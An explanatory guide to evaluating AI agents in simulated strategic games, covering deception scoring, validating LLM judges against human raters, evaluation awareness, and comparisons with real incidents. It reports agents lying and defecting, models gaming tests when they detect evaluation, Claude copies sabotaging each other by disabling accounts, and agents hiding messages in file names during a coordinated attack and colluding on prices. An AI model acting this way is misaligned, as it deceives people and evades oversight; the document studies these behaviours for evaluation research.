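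In *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 11 AI models and 50 people played 24 games, including a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an auction and a simplified form of poker. Code scored what the players did, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored their stated reasons and their messages.

Coded rules need testing too. In the study's Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split 10 units and the other accepts or refuses. The code scores an offer's fairness as 1 minus the distance between the proposer's share and one half, so a proposer who keeps everything still gets 0.5 out of 1. In the auction, the score averages four indicators, so a successful cartel loses marks for collusion but can gain them for low bids, high payoffs and holding together. An evaluator could find both problems by scoring a scripted player that keeps everything and a scripted cartel.

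Scoring the process as well as the result can show things that a coded score misses. In one ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, Kimi K2 Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and defected in the last. Xie and colleagues give these scores out of 100:

| | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct, scored by code | 95 | 93 | 12 |
| Concern for mutual benefit in stated reasons | 88 | 71 | 28 |
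| Self-interest in stated reasons | 34 | 63 | 94 |
| Strength of commitments in messages | 79 | 55 | 22 |

The coded score hardly changed before the defection, but the other scores were already rising by the middle rounds. The prompt had told the agent to maximise its own payoff and explain how each action did this. These instructions could account for some self-interested language, but not for the increase, since they stayed the same throughout. But the scores don't establish deception. The agent kept a friendly tone and avoided clear commitments about the last round, so a scorer that counts only broken promises could correctly report none.

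### Writing the guide and planting the cases

Before comparing scorers, the evaluator needs a coding guide, a set of written rules for what counts as an instance of the conduct. The question "Was Ana deceptive?" is too broad, so the guide can split it into three that are easier to answer: did she make or imply a factual claim, was it false, and had she seen information that showed it was false? The evaluator can then count a statement as a lie only if all three answers are yes.

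Xie and colleagues sorted messages into 15 categories, such as promises, threats, accusations and deception. Two annotators labelled trial episodes together, revising the category definitions until the definitions stopped changing, and then labelled new messages independently. If they had labelled the trial episodes again instead, they might have agreed only because they had already discussed them.

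Each message got only one label, so a false promise could not be labelled as both a commitment and deception. In one of the study's examples, an agent wrote in round nine, "I will keep cooperating to the end", and defected in round ten. The message was labelled a commitment, and the consistency check recorded the violation separately. An evaluator who counted only messages labelled as deception would have missed it. The guide should therefore allow a message to have both labels.

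The guide also has to specify what raters see, and when. The language model in this study received each message together with the sender's action in that round. A scorer needs the action to check whether the message matched it, but knowing the action can also affect how the scorer reads the message. A rater who knows that Ben kept his remaining apples is more likely to take "We'll see about the sixth" for a promise. It is better for raters to label the message first and then see the action.

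The evaluator then plants cases whose correct labels are known. Innocent look-alikes are just as important as lies, because a scorer that flags every mention of a rival's price would catch all the lies about prices. The most useful cases keep the sentence the same and change the facts. For example, Ana can say "The stall across the square asks 5 coins" in four situations:

| What is true | Correct label |
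|---|---|
| There is no stall, and Ana has seen the empty square | Lie |
| The stall exists and asks 5 coins | True statement |
| The stall asked 5 coins when Ana looked, but has since raised its price | Honest mistake |
| There is no stall, and Ana has never looked | Unfounded claim, which the guide has to classify |

A scorer given only the dialogue can't tell these cases apart, so any difference in its labels must come from guessing. If a scorer is given the stored facts and still labels every case the same, it isn't using those facts.

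To test a fairness score, the evaluator can plant one agent that courteously keeps 8 out of 10 coins and another that grudgingly splits them evenly. If the scorer rates the courteous agent as fairer, it is measuring politeness instead of fairness.

Scripted lies may be easier to catch than an agent's own. To get lies in each agent's style, the evaluator can instruct the agent to deceive in some episodes and keep those in which it did, as checked against the stored facts. Instructed agents may lie more clumsily or more carefully than they otherwise would, so it helps to include any spontaneous lies already found in the logs.

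### Agreement beyond chance

Next, human raters label a sample without knowing which model wrote each message, which cases are planted or what the scorer decided. At least two people should label every item independently. If they can't agree, the guide is probably unclear, and there isn't yet a reliable standard for judging the scorer.

The percentage of matching labels can be misleading when the conduct is rare. Suppose two raters read 200 statements and each marks 20 as deceptive. Ten of the statements they mark are the same, and both raters leave 170 unmarked. They agree on 180 statements, or 90%, but on only 10 of the 30 that at least one of them considered deceptive.

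Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If each rater marked 10% of statements at random, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Randolph's kappa, another version, assumes that chance would spread labels evenly over the categories. With two categories, chance agreement is 50%, so the same labels give (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80. Evaluators therefore have to report which version they used. The two annotators in the study by Xie and colleagues reached a high Cohen's kappa of 0.82. This shows that people could apply the categories consistently, but it doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.5 applied them in the same way.

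### From a test result to a corrected rate

Suppose the scorer flags 30 of 50 planted deceptions. Its estimated sensitivity is 0.60, with a 95% interval of about 0.46 to 0.72. If it also leaves 95 of 100 innocent statements unflagged, its estimated specificity is 0.95, with an interval of about 0.89 to 0.98.

The innocent statements need to resemble those in real episodes. If all 100 are difficult look-alikes, the test will understate specificity. For example, if the scorer clears 80% of look-alikes and 99% of ordinary statements, and look-alikes make up a tenth of the innocent statements in real episodes, its overall specificity is 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.97.

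With both numbers, the evaluator can turn round the earlier formula for the recorded rate to estimate the true rate of deception:

true rate = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

A recorded rate of 21.5% becomes (0.215 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.165/0.55 = 30%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect medical test.

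The result is less precise than it looks because it depends on the scorer's sensitivity. With the recorded rate and specificity fixed, a sensitivity of 0.46 would give a true rate of 40%, and 0.72 would give 25%. If the recorded rate is only 4%, the formula gives an impossible true rate of about −2%. A scorer that wrongly flags 5% of innocent statements would record about 5% even for a completely honest agent, so a recorded 4% provides no evidence of deception.

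The correction fails when sensitivity differs between agents and the evaluator knows only the average. In the earlier example of misrecorded defections, agent B hid its conduct so well that sensitivity for B was 0.2, compared with 0.6 for agent A. The average is 0.4, and specificity is 0.95 for both:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 30% |
| Recorded rate | 10.5% | 9.5% |
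| Corrected with the average sensitivity | 15.7% | 12.9% |
| Corrected with each agent's own sensitivity | 10% | 30% |

Applying the same correction formula to every agent can't fix the ranking, because an agent with a higher recorded rate will also have a higher corrected rate. Each type of agent therefore needs its own test.

Testing the scorer takes many more planted cases when agents hide their conduct well. If the scorer flags 10 of 50 planted cases for B, the interval for sensitivity is about 0.11 to 0.33, and B's corrected rate could be from about 16% to over 70%. With 50 flagged out of 250, the range for the corrected rate narrows to about 22% to 43%. These ranges don't include uncertainty in the recorded rate or the specificity.

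### How well language models have matched human raters

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) made an early comparison between GPT-4 and human judges. In its text environment, two characters with private goals talk for up to 20 turns. One might want to sell a car for at least $3,400 while the other wants to pay less. The researchers sampled 200 episodes, had crowd workers rate each character on seven dimensions, and gave GPT-4 the same instructions. The human raters agreed only moderately with one another, with a Randolph's kappa of 0.503.

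The table shows how closely GPT-4's scores followed the average human scores. A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship:

| Dimension | A model played the character | A person played the character |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial benefit | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Following social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
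| Gaining knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Keeping secrets | 0.22 | Not reported |

GPT-4's ratings correlated best with people's on goals and much less on secrets and social rules, the dimensions closest to misconduct. GPT-4 also tended to be more lenient than people on both. Correlation doesn't measure leniency, because a scorer that always gives 2 points too many can still have a correlation of 1 with human ratings. The correlation for secrets may be low partly because characters rarely leaked them. By GPT-4's own ratings, the models averaged between −0.14 and −0.07 on a scale from −10 to 0. With so few leaks, a handful of disagreements can change the correlation a lot. Planting 50 leaks would have shown more clearly how well GPT-4 scores them.

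GPT-4's scores for financial benefit also correlated almost twice as strongly with human ratings when models played the characters as when people did. An evaluator who tested it only on model-played characters would have overestimated how well it could score human players on this dimension.

Training an agent on a scorer's ratings can create a similar difference between agents. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) trained a small model, Mistral-7B, to get higher scores from GPT-4 for achieving its goals. Human raters also saw an improvement, but the gap between GPT-4's scores and theirs grew during training. The gap was smaller for an agent that ran on GPT-4. Human raters gave that agent 5.25 and the best trained agent 4.29, a larger difference than in GPT-4's scores. An evaluator should therefore avoid scoring an agent with the same model that rated it during training.

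GPT-4 is an old model, and current models may well be better raters, but the evidence from newer studies lacks detail. Xie and colleagues had three experts check 200 episodes and report "strong agreement" between Claude Opus 4.5 and them, but give no figures, so readers cannot calculate the sensitivity for each agent. They say the disagreements mostly concerned borderline types of message, not deception.

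Claude Opus 4.5 was also one of the models being scored. The researchers rescored some episodes with another model and got the same main findings. They also found no statistically significant sign that the judge favoured models from its own company. This is reassuring, but a small test can easily miss a small bias. They ran the judge five times on each item and combined the answers. As with a game master, repeated runs of one model don't remove its consistent mistakes, so changing the judge is the stronger test.

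Process scores are also easy to misinterpret. A low communication score in the poker game may reflect good strategy, because the judge rewards clear, credible messages that match the player's actions, while a poker player sometimes does better by hiding a weak hand. GPT-5 pro scored 92 for its stated reasons and 60 for its messages in that game. It also had a 17-point gap between these scores in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where clear messages are more useful, so poker tactics can't fully explain the study's main finding that models built for extended reasoning think well but communicate poorly.

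Xie and colleagues also conclude that people's actions, reasons and messages are more consistent than those of models. This is true in the poker game, but four models were more consistent than people in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The paper's list of data collected from the human players doesn't include written reasons, so it is unclear what the judge read to score their reasoning.

### Judges that take part in the episode

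A scorer that only reads logs can't assess how an agent handles a broken promise if nobody broke one. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge*, by Ryu, Kim and colleagues at the game company KRAFTON (2026), addresses this by making the judge a character in the simulation, so that it can create the situations it needs. The test world is a household of five family members, one of them played by the judge. For example, the judge can ask another character to fetch a coffee and then watch whether it arrives, because agreeing to the request isn't enough to pass.

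The judge could easily give away the right answer, so a separate call to the model checks each planned remark. When testing whether a parent protects a child, the judge may say that the child is reaching for a big knife, but not that this is dangerous. The judge's words and actions never count as evidence about the agent.

The researchers compared this judge with one that read a finished log and another that could also search the log. All three ran on GPT-5.4-mini and used the same scoring rules to decide whether characters met 32 criteria for social behaviour:

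| | Reads a log | Searches a log | Takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with a pass or fail verdict | 56% | 54% | 92% |
| Verdicts matching human labels | 33% | 40% | 70% |
| Passes correctly identified | 73 of 114 | 58 of 114 | 93 of 114 |
| Failures correctly identified | 12 of 144 | 46 of 144 | 87 of 144 |

Taking part helped most with conflict, where the judge that took part reached a verdict in every case and the others did so in about one in five. However, a judge that found too little evidence for a verdict was counted as wrong, even if the log contained nothing relevant. Dividing the share of matches by the share of verdicts gives a rough accuracy for the cases each judge decided, which is about 76% for the judge that took part, 74% for the one that searched the log and 59% for the one that only read it. Compared with searching the log, taking part mostly increased the number of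 cases the judge could decide rather than the accuracy of its decisions.

Even the best judge missed 57 of the 144 failures, a sensitivity of about 0.60. Ryu and colleagues don't report how many people supplied the human labels or how well they agreed, so some of the misses may be errors in the labels.

Two features of this design need changing before an evaluator uses it to compare agents. The judge adapts its next step to what the agent has done, so different agents may face different tests. Also, one serious failure outweighs any number of successes, so agents that prompt more questions would look worse. If an agent breaks 10% of its promises, a judge that gives it one chance to break a promise will fail it 10% of the time, but a judge that gives it five chances will fail it about 41% of the time. The evaluator can avoid both problems by giving every agent the same situations the same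 number of times and reporting failures per opportunity.

A judge that takes part also changes what it measures, because it becomes a co-player. In a strategic test, its read-only access to other characters' memories could give it information that an ordinary player wouldn't have. It would be safer to have a scripted player create the situation and a separate scorer read the result.

### When human raters miss the lie too

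People also miss lies, so a scorer that matches human labels may only be repeating human mistakes. This is a serious problem because shared mistakes make the scorer look better than it is.

Suppose 1,000 statements include 200 lies. Human raters catch 140 of the lies and make no false accusations. The scorer catches 120, so its real sensitivity is 0.60, and it wrongly flags 40 of the 800 honest statements. If it caught only the more obvious lies, all 120 may be among the 140 that the raters caught. Its sensitivity measured against the human labels would then be 120/140, or 0.86. The correction formula would change the scorer's recorded lying rate from 16% to 14%, the rate the human raters found, while the true rate is 20%.

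If the scorer's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors, its measured sensitivity will be about right. But it will correctly flag about 36 of the 60 lies that the raters missed, and each will count as a false alarm, so its specificity will appear to be 0.91 instead of 0.95.

The true state of the simulation is a better reference than human judges for questions about facts that the environment stored before the agent spoke, such as how many coins Ana had, whether a stall existed and whether Ben delivered a sixth apple. Combined with a record of what Ana had seen, it can also show whether she knew her statement was false. No human rater can work this out from a convincing sentence alone. However, the facts must come from code or a log of what happened. If the game master wrote them in prose, comparing the scorer with them may only show that one language model agrees with another.

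Stored facts alone can't show what an agent meant. If Ana says, "The stall across the square asked 5 coins last week", and knows that the stall has since closed, her statement is true but likely to mislead Ben. A check against the price list would only confirm that it is true. Human raters are a better reference here, provided they can see both the conversation and the stored facts. They can label each case first from the conversation alone and then with the facts, which shows how many lies they could detect only with the facts.

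Some cases will remain unclear. If half the raters think "We'll see about the sixth" is a promise and half don't, a majority vote would hide the disagreement. The evaluator should leave such cases out when calculating sensitivity and specificity. As with unreadable actions, the evaluator should also report how many there were for each agent and whether counting them all as promises would change the ranking.

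## Checking whether simulated conduct predicts conduct elsewhere

Suppose the game master and the scorer pass all their tests, and an agent lies in 25% of the market scenes in which lying would benefit it. That rate may still be a poor guide to how the agent would treat a real supplier. The agent may behave differently because it recognises a test. Its co-players may react in ways that people wouldn't, and the game master may allow actions that real software would block. The scenario may also lack the conditions that lead to trouble in practice. An evaluator can check for each problem by comparing the simulation with something outside it.

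### How often models notice a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being evaluated. The simplest way to measure it is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which Needham and colleagues did this with nine models and 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, where people scored 0.996. All the models guessed "test" too often, and some treated the question as a sign of a test. The study shows that models can often tell the difference when asked, but not how often they think about it unprompted.

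Researchers measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported a rise from 1–2% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% with an experimental model. Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, tests models for deception. According to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned testing so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

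Counting mentions misses models that notice a test but don't write it down. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers the related model Claude Mythos 5, says that Mythos 5's awareness is significant and "not always verbalized". Researchers therefore also use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes distinguished test from deployment prompts in all six models examined, with scores above 0.7 on a similar scale. But a probe can pick up any difference between the two sets of prompts, including subject or style, and the model may not use that difference when deciding what to do.

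In a world run by a game master, there is often no need to test whether a model can detect the simulation. A prompt that begins "You are Ana, a buyer at a fish market" already makes it clear that the situation is invented, and the models in Vending-Bench Arena reportedly recognised that they were in a simulation. The evaluator needs to know whether this awareness changes their conduct.

### Whether noticing changes what models do

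One method is to steer a model, or alter its internal activity, so that it thinks less about testing. Hobbhahn describes how Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. According to a passage Ivanov quotes, suppressing one internal pattern in Opus 4.6 moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while random changes had much smaller effects.

This may be evidence that the models had been behaving well because they noticed the test, but *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that steering might also change behaviour directly. If the pattern that represents "this is a test" overlaps with the one that makes a model refuse harmful requests, suppressing the first also weakens the second. In the paper's experiments, a further intervention partly restored refusals while the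 model still mentioned tests less, so the two effects can be partly separated.

Changing the prompt avoids this problem. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added one line to the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a couple of days' work, which peralice calls very tentative.

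The exact wording of such a line matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a marker when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because someone can also evaluate a deployed model. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli describes an experiment with a different kind of line. Ten models followed a rule more often when told that their answers might be monitored, by an average of about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model.

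The most informative comparison is with real work. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' conduct in a safety test with their conduct in similar real situations. The test measured whether agents respect warnings they come across during a task. The real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

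All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Evaluators usually fear the opposite, that models behave well only while being tested. The models' beliefs about what was being tested seem to explain the drop. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. This makes sense because a model on guard against planted instructions has a reason to ignore a warning.

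Hsu and Arnesen then changed the prompts. Telling the agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective improved performance substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered performance. The peralice result may fit this pattern, since the added line mentioned "agent behaviour" and so hinted at what the benchmark measured. Six models are a small sample. The test and the real cases also matched only approximately, but the prompt experiment doesn't depend on that match.

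Models may also try to please whoever they think is testing them. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering a model towards sycophancy increased its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it towards scheming. A visible score can have a similar effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately trained on badly designed tasks. It cheated on graded tasks but refused ordinary harmful requests. It complied with those requests only when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. This is another reason to suspect that Vending-Bench's focus on the final balance encourages misconduct.

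To test for this, the evaluator can run the same market scene in several versions that differ by one sentence. One version says nothing about testing, another says that this is a test, a third calls it a test of bargaining skill and a fourth calls it a test of honesty. Suppose the agent lies in 40% of episodes when it believes the test is about bargaining and in 10% when it believes the test is about honesty. If it guesses each objective half the time in the version that says nothing, it will lie in 25% of episodes. If a newer model guesses "honesty" 80% of the time, its rate falls to

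0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%.

If both models knew the objective, the newer one would lie exactly as often as the old one, even though it seems more honest. Reporting the 10% and the 40% along with the overall rate would show this.

A more realistic scenario can help, such as one that starts from a real exchange. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes anonymised conversations from an earlier model's real use and has the new model continue them. But Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next, and that inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal the simulation. If a game master forgets how many coins Ana has, the mistake therefore distorts the outcome and reminds the agent that the world is fake.

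### Comparing simulated players with people

Many simulations use language models to play people, such as customers or villagers. The direct check is to repeat an experiment already done with people and compare the results.

Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, used the game Port of Mars to check whether simulated conduct predicts conduct elsewhere. In each round, five players divide their time between maintaining a Mars settlement's shared infrastructure and collecting resources that help them win points. If the infrastructure fails, everyone loses. Players can also use "dirty cards", which earn points but damage the infrastructure. Slumbers and colleagues chose the game partly because little has been written about it, so a model is less likely to repeat strategies from its training data.

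In the original experiment, a survey sorted the human players into four cultural groups. Slumbers and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash descriptions of the same groups and had it play all the characters:

| Group | Dirty cards used, people | Dirty cards used, model | Time on infrastructure, people | Time on infrastructure, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 14.3% | 15% | 51.4 | 13 |
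| Egalitarian individualist | 14% | 13% | 52.5 | 17 |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 11.5% | 7% | 51.7 | 34 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 8% | 4% | 47.5 | 32 |

For dirty cards, the model put the four groups in the same order as the human data. A random order would match 1 time in 24, so this is encouraging but modest evidence, especially as the ranking by points matched only partly. People in all four groups spent about the same amount of time on infrastructure, but the model's communitarians spent roughly twice as much as its individualists. The model seems to have acted out the descriptions more strongly than people act on their values.

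Slumbers and colleagues describe this as partial validation because they ran only two of four recommended checks. They tested whether behaviour follows from a character's description and whether the differences between groups match human data. They didn't test whether readers could tell the model's text from human text or work out a character's background from its behaviour. The clearest case of deception occurred in conversation, when a competitive character acting as leader told the others that "the Port's health comes first" while privately planning to contribute as little as possible. The study can't show whether human leaders do this as often, because it had no human conversation logs to compare with the model's.

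In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins used Concordia and GPT-4o to repeat two well-known human experiments. In the first, one player keeps $10 instead of sharing it, and an observer can pay $2 to reduce that player's winnings by $6. People later placed more trust in observers who had punished than in those who hadn't, and the punishers were more trustworthy.

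The simplest version of the agent punished every time, which left no non-punishers to compare them with. Giving the agents different personalities produced some variation, but other agents still trusted punishers no more than anyone else. Agents did send punishers more money, about 22% more, once Cross and colleagues added a prompt to reflect on the other player's thoughts.

In the second experiment, players could contribute to a shared fund, gossip about one another and, in one version, vote to exclude someone. The same agents reproduced three of the six patterns found in people. Prompting them to think about long-term earnings raised this to five. With a prompt about emotions instead, the agents matched people less well, because they contributed less when exclusion was possible than when they could only gossip, the reverse of the human result.

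Adding components until the agents reproduce the human results fits a model to known data, so the match is weak evidence that the agents would predict anything new. The stronger test is whether they can predict a result that nobody used to build them. Cross and colleagues made such a prediction, that 64.8% of observers would punish in public but only 48.9% in private. They left checking it with people to future work.

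Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, made a broader comparison. They selected 45 findings from 12 human studies, all supported by later research, and tested ten models with four kinds of character description. Their main score measures whether the simulated and human data support the same conclusion. In its simpler form, if *h* is the probability that an effect exists given the human data and *a* is the probability given the simulated data, the score is

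*ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*).

If both are 0.95, the score is 0.905. If the simulated data suggest no effect, so that *a* is 0.05, the score drops to 0.095. For effects that can go either way, another version of the score also takes direction into account.

Four of the studies concerned strategic interaction, including a trust game and a comparison of offers when the other player can or can't refuse. Scores for this group ranged from 0.19 to 0.65, and 32 of the 40 combinations of model and description scored below 0.5. Across all 12 studies, half the simulated results either lacked an effect that people had shown or reversed its direction. Even when the direction was right, 54% of simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the size of the human ones. Telling a model to act as a human participant didn't reliably help. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model prompted to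 act as "a typical customer" will bargain as a typical customer would.

### When resemblance to people matters

These mismatches are serious for social science because the simulated players are meant to represent people. If every simulated player punishes but only some people do, the simulation gives the wrong answer.

Differences from human behaviour needn't matter when the AI agent is the subject of the evaluation. An evaluator who wants to know how a GPT-4o agent treats selfish players would report the 100% punishment rate as a result. Adding personalities to make the rate look more human would replace the agent under test with a different one. If an agent bargains more ruthlessly than any person, it would score poorly on resemblance to humans, but a buyer of the system needs to know about its ruthlessness.

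If simulated co-players stand in for people the agent will meet, it matters how closely they resemble those people. Suppose an evaluator is choosing among five AI sales agents that will negotiate with human customers, and a language model plays the customers. If the simulated customers accept excuses that people would reject, the agents that make the most excuses will rank too high. To check for this, the evaluator can replace the simulated customers with people in a sample of episodes and see whether the ranking changes.

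### Conflict on real machines

The game master can also produce outcomes that real software would not, making the simulation a poor guide to real work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment without a game master. Three copies of a Claude model each had their own virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that runs real programs. Each had to rewrite the same program, stored on a fourth machine, in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. They had four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes for each model.

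All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled other agents' accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their own code as someone else's. A conflict ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all agreed to a solution. The other conflicts remained unsettled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of episodes, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled.

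The setup removes the simulated game master that decides outcomes. If an agent tries to lock another agent's account, the operating system either carries out the command or returns an error, however persuasively the agent described its plan. The shared program also stays in one language until an agent changes it, so a game master can't invent a compromise.

Real software can also produce consequences that a game master would be unlikely to work out. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs, and they sent it automatic requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted only 117 jobs. A game master that resolves one described action at a time would probably have reported only that the queue was busy.

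The setup still needs a scorer, and a single label for each episode can leave out much of what happened. Some Mythos 5 episodes labelled as truces began with one agent locking out the others and then reversing the lockout. An evaluator who cares about sabotage would have to count these lockouts separately.

Much of the situation also remains artificial. Anthropic wrote the contradictory instructions, though it drew on behaviour seen in real use. All three agents ran on the same model, which made them unusually alike. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of their code. The agents also had enough access to lock each other out, which a careful company might not allow.

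A model can also notice that it is being tested when it runs on real machines. Anthropic doesn't report how often the agents in this conflict suspected a test. At the release of Opus 4.8, Anthropic said its assessment had found that the model's awareness of being tested and reasoning about grading had "only modest behavioral effects". Mythos 5 often doesn't mention such awareness, so it is harder to rule out that it agreed to some of the truces to look good to an evaluator.

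An evaluator can use logs from experiments like this one to test a game master, as Saban and colleagues checked simulators against real software. The game master makes sabotage too easy if a script that failed on the real machine because of a typing error succeeds in the simulation, and too hard if it invents an administrator who stops every script.

### What incidents can add

Incidents show what agents have done when nobody planned the outcome. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, examines three. In the first, OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and left each other hidden messages in file names on a compromised system. In the second, copies of Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, and the model pressured a volunteer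 programmer to accept malicious code. In the third, a hacking group split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents.

Anderson concludes that current evaluations fail to measure what groups of agents can do and tend to do. He notes that Vending-Bench Arena is the only multi-agent evaluation in the reports that developers publish with their models, apart from some basic tests for Claude Opus 5. This is a strong argument about developers' published tests, but it leaves out academic work such as the Concordia Contest. Even so, a market with three competing sellers or a haggling contest probably wouldn't reveal that agents build a message board out of file names. Testing agents one at a time wouldn't reveal it either, and would also miss behaviour that agents copy from their peers. Some of the OpenAI agents, for example, justified continuing the attack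 by saying that their peers were doing it.

Incidents are a poor guide to how often something happens, because we learn only about those that somebody detected and disclosed. Two of these three also took place during evaluations, so they don't show how agents behave outside tests. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring and used models that refused fewer hacking requests. The motive is also uncertain, since Anderson describes the agents as trying to get the answers to their test, while METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scorer.

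An evaluator can still test a simulation against a past incident. The evaluator recreates the conditions just before it, such as a task that agents can't solve honestly, other agents that have started to cheat, and a shared system not intended for messages. The evaluator then runs the model involved and several others, without telling them what happened. A useful simulation should produce similar conduct at least occasionally, and more often with the model involved than with the others.

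The game master's rules limit which conduct can appear in the simulation. If agents can communicate only through a coded message field, they can't create a hidden board. If the game master accepts free text, an agent can put a message in a file name. Another agent will see it only if the game master includes file names in that agent's observations. The evaluator should also recreate ordinary situations in which real agents behaved well. Otherwise, a scenario that makes every agent misbehave would pass the test.

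Some evidence suggests that incidents make good material for tests. After problems with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI built evaluations from the failures it had observed, and says that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in real use. This is OpenAI's account of its own work and concerns individual agents, but multi-agent simulations still need this kind of link between test and practice.

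### One problem in three environments

The most direct test would give the same agents the same strategic problem in three settings: a coded game, a world run by a game master, and an environment with real tools. No such study is well known, though one may exist. Several results come close. In a simple pricing game, Anthropic's agents agreed on minimum prices, and they matched one another's prices to the penny even without private messages. Models in Vending-Bench Arena also formed cartels. Because collusion appeared in two such different markets, it probably isn't peculiar to either. But the experiments used different rules and mostly different models, so they can't show whether the models that collude most in one market also collude most in the other.

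The closest check is Hsu and Arnesen's comparison of tests and real use, although it involved neither a game master nor strategic problems among agents. Their results show why the order of the models matters as well as the average gap between test and real use. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 points, so a model that is 20 points better than another in real use could be about 7 points worse in the test.

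The shared computer system would suit the missing study. Suppose three agents need to run jobs on a machine with 12 slots. Each could use six, but if they request more than 12 in total, the machine stops and nobody gets any that round. In the coded game, agents choose a number from 0 to 6 and can send messages. In the game master's version, they describe what they do in a story about a research laboratory. In the version with real tools, they submit jobs to an actual queue. The number of agents and rounds, the payoffs and what each agent knows should be the same in all three.

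Using real tools also takes technical skill, which could distort the comparison. An agent that never sabotages the queue may not know how, so the evaluator should test that ability separately. The same problem arises with a count of zero lies.

The evaluator then ranks the agents by how often they break an agreement to share the places. Take six invented agents, with rank 1 for the most reliable:

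| Agent | Coded game | Game master | Real tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| F | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. If *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks and *n* is the number of agents, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Identical rankings give a correlation of 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The rankings from the coded game and the game master's version differ by one place for four agents, so the sum of squared differences is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/210 = 0.89. The correlation with real tools is 0.54 for the game master's version and 0.20 for the coded game.

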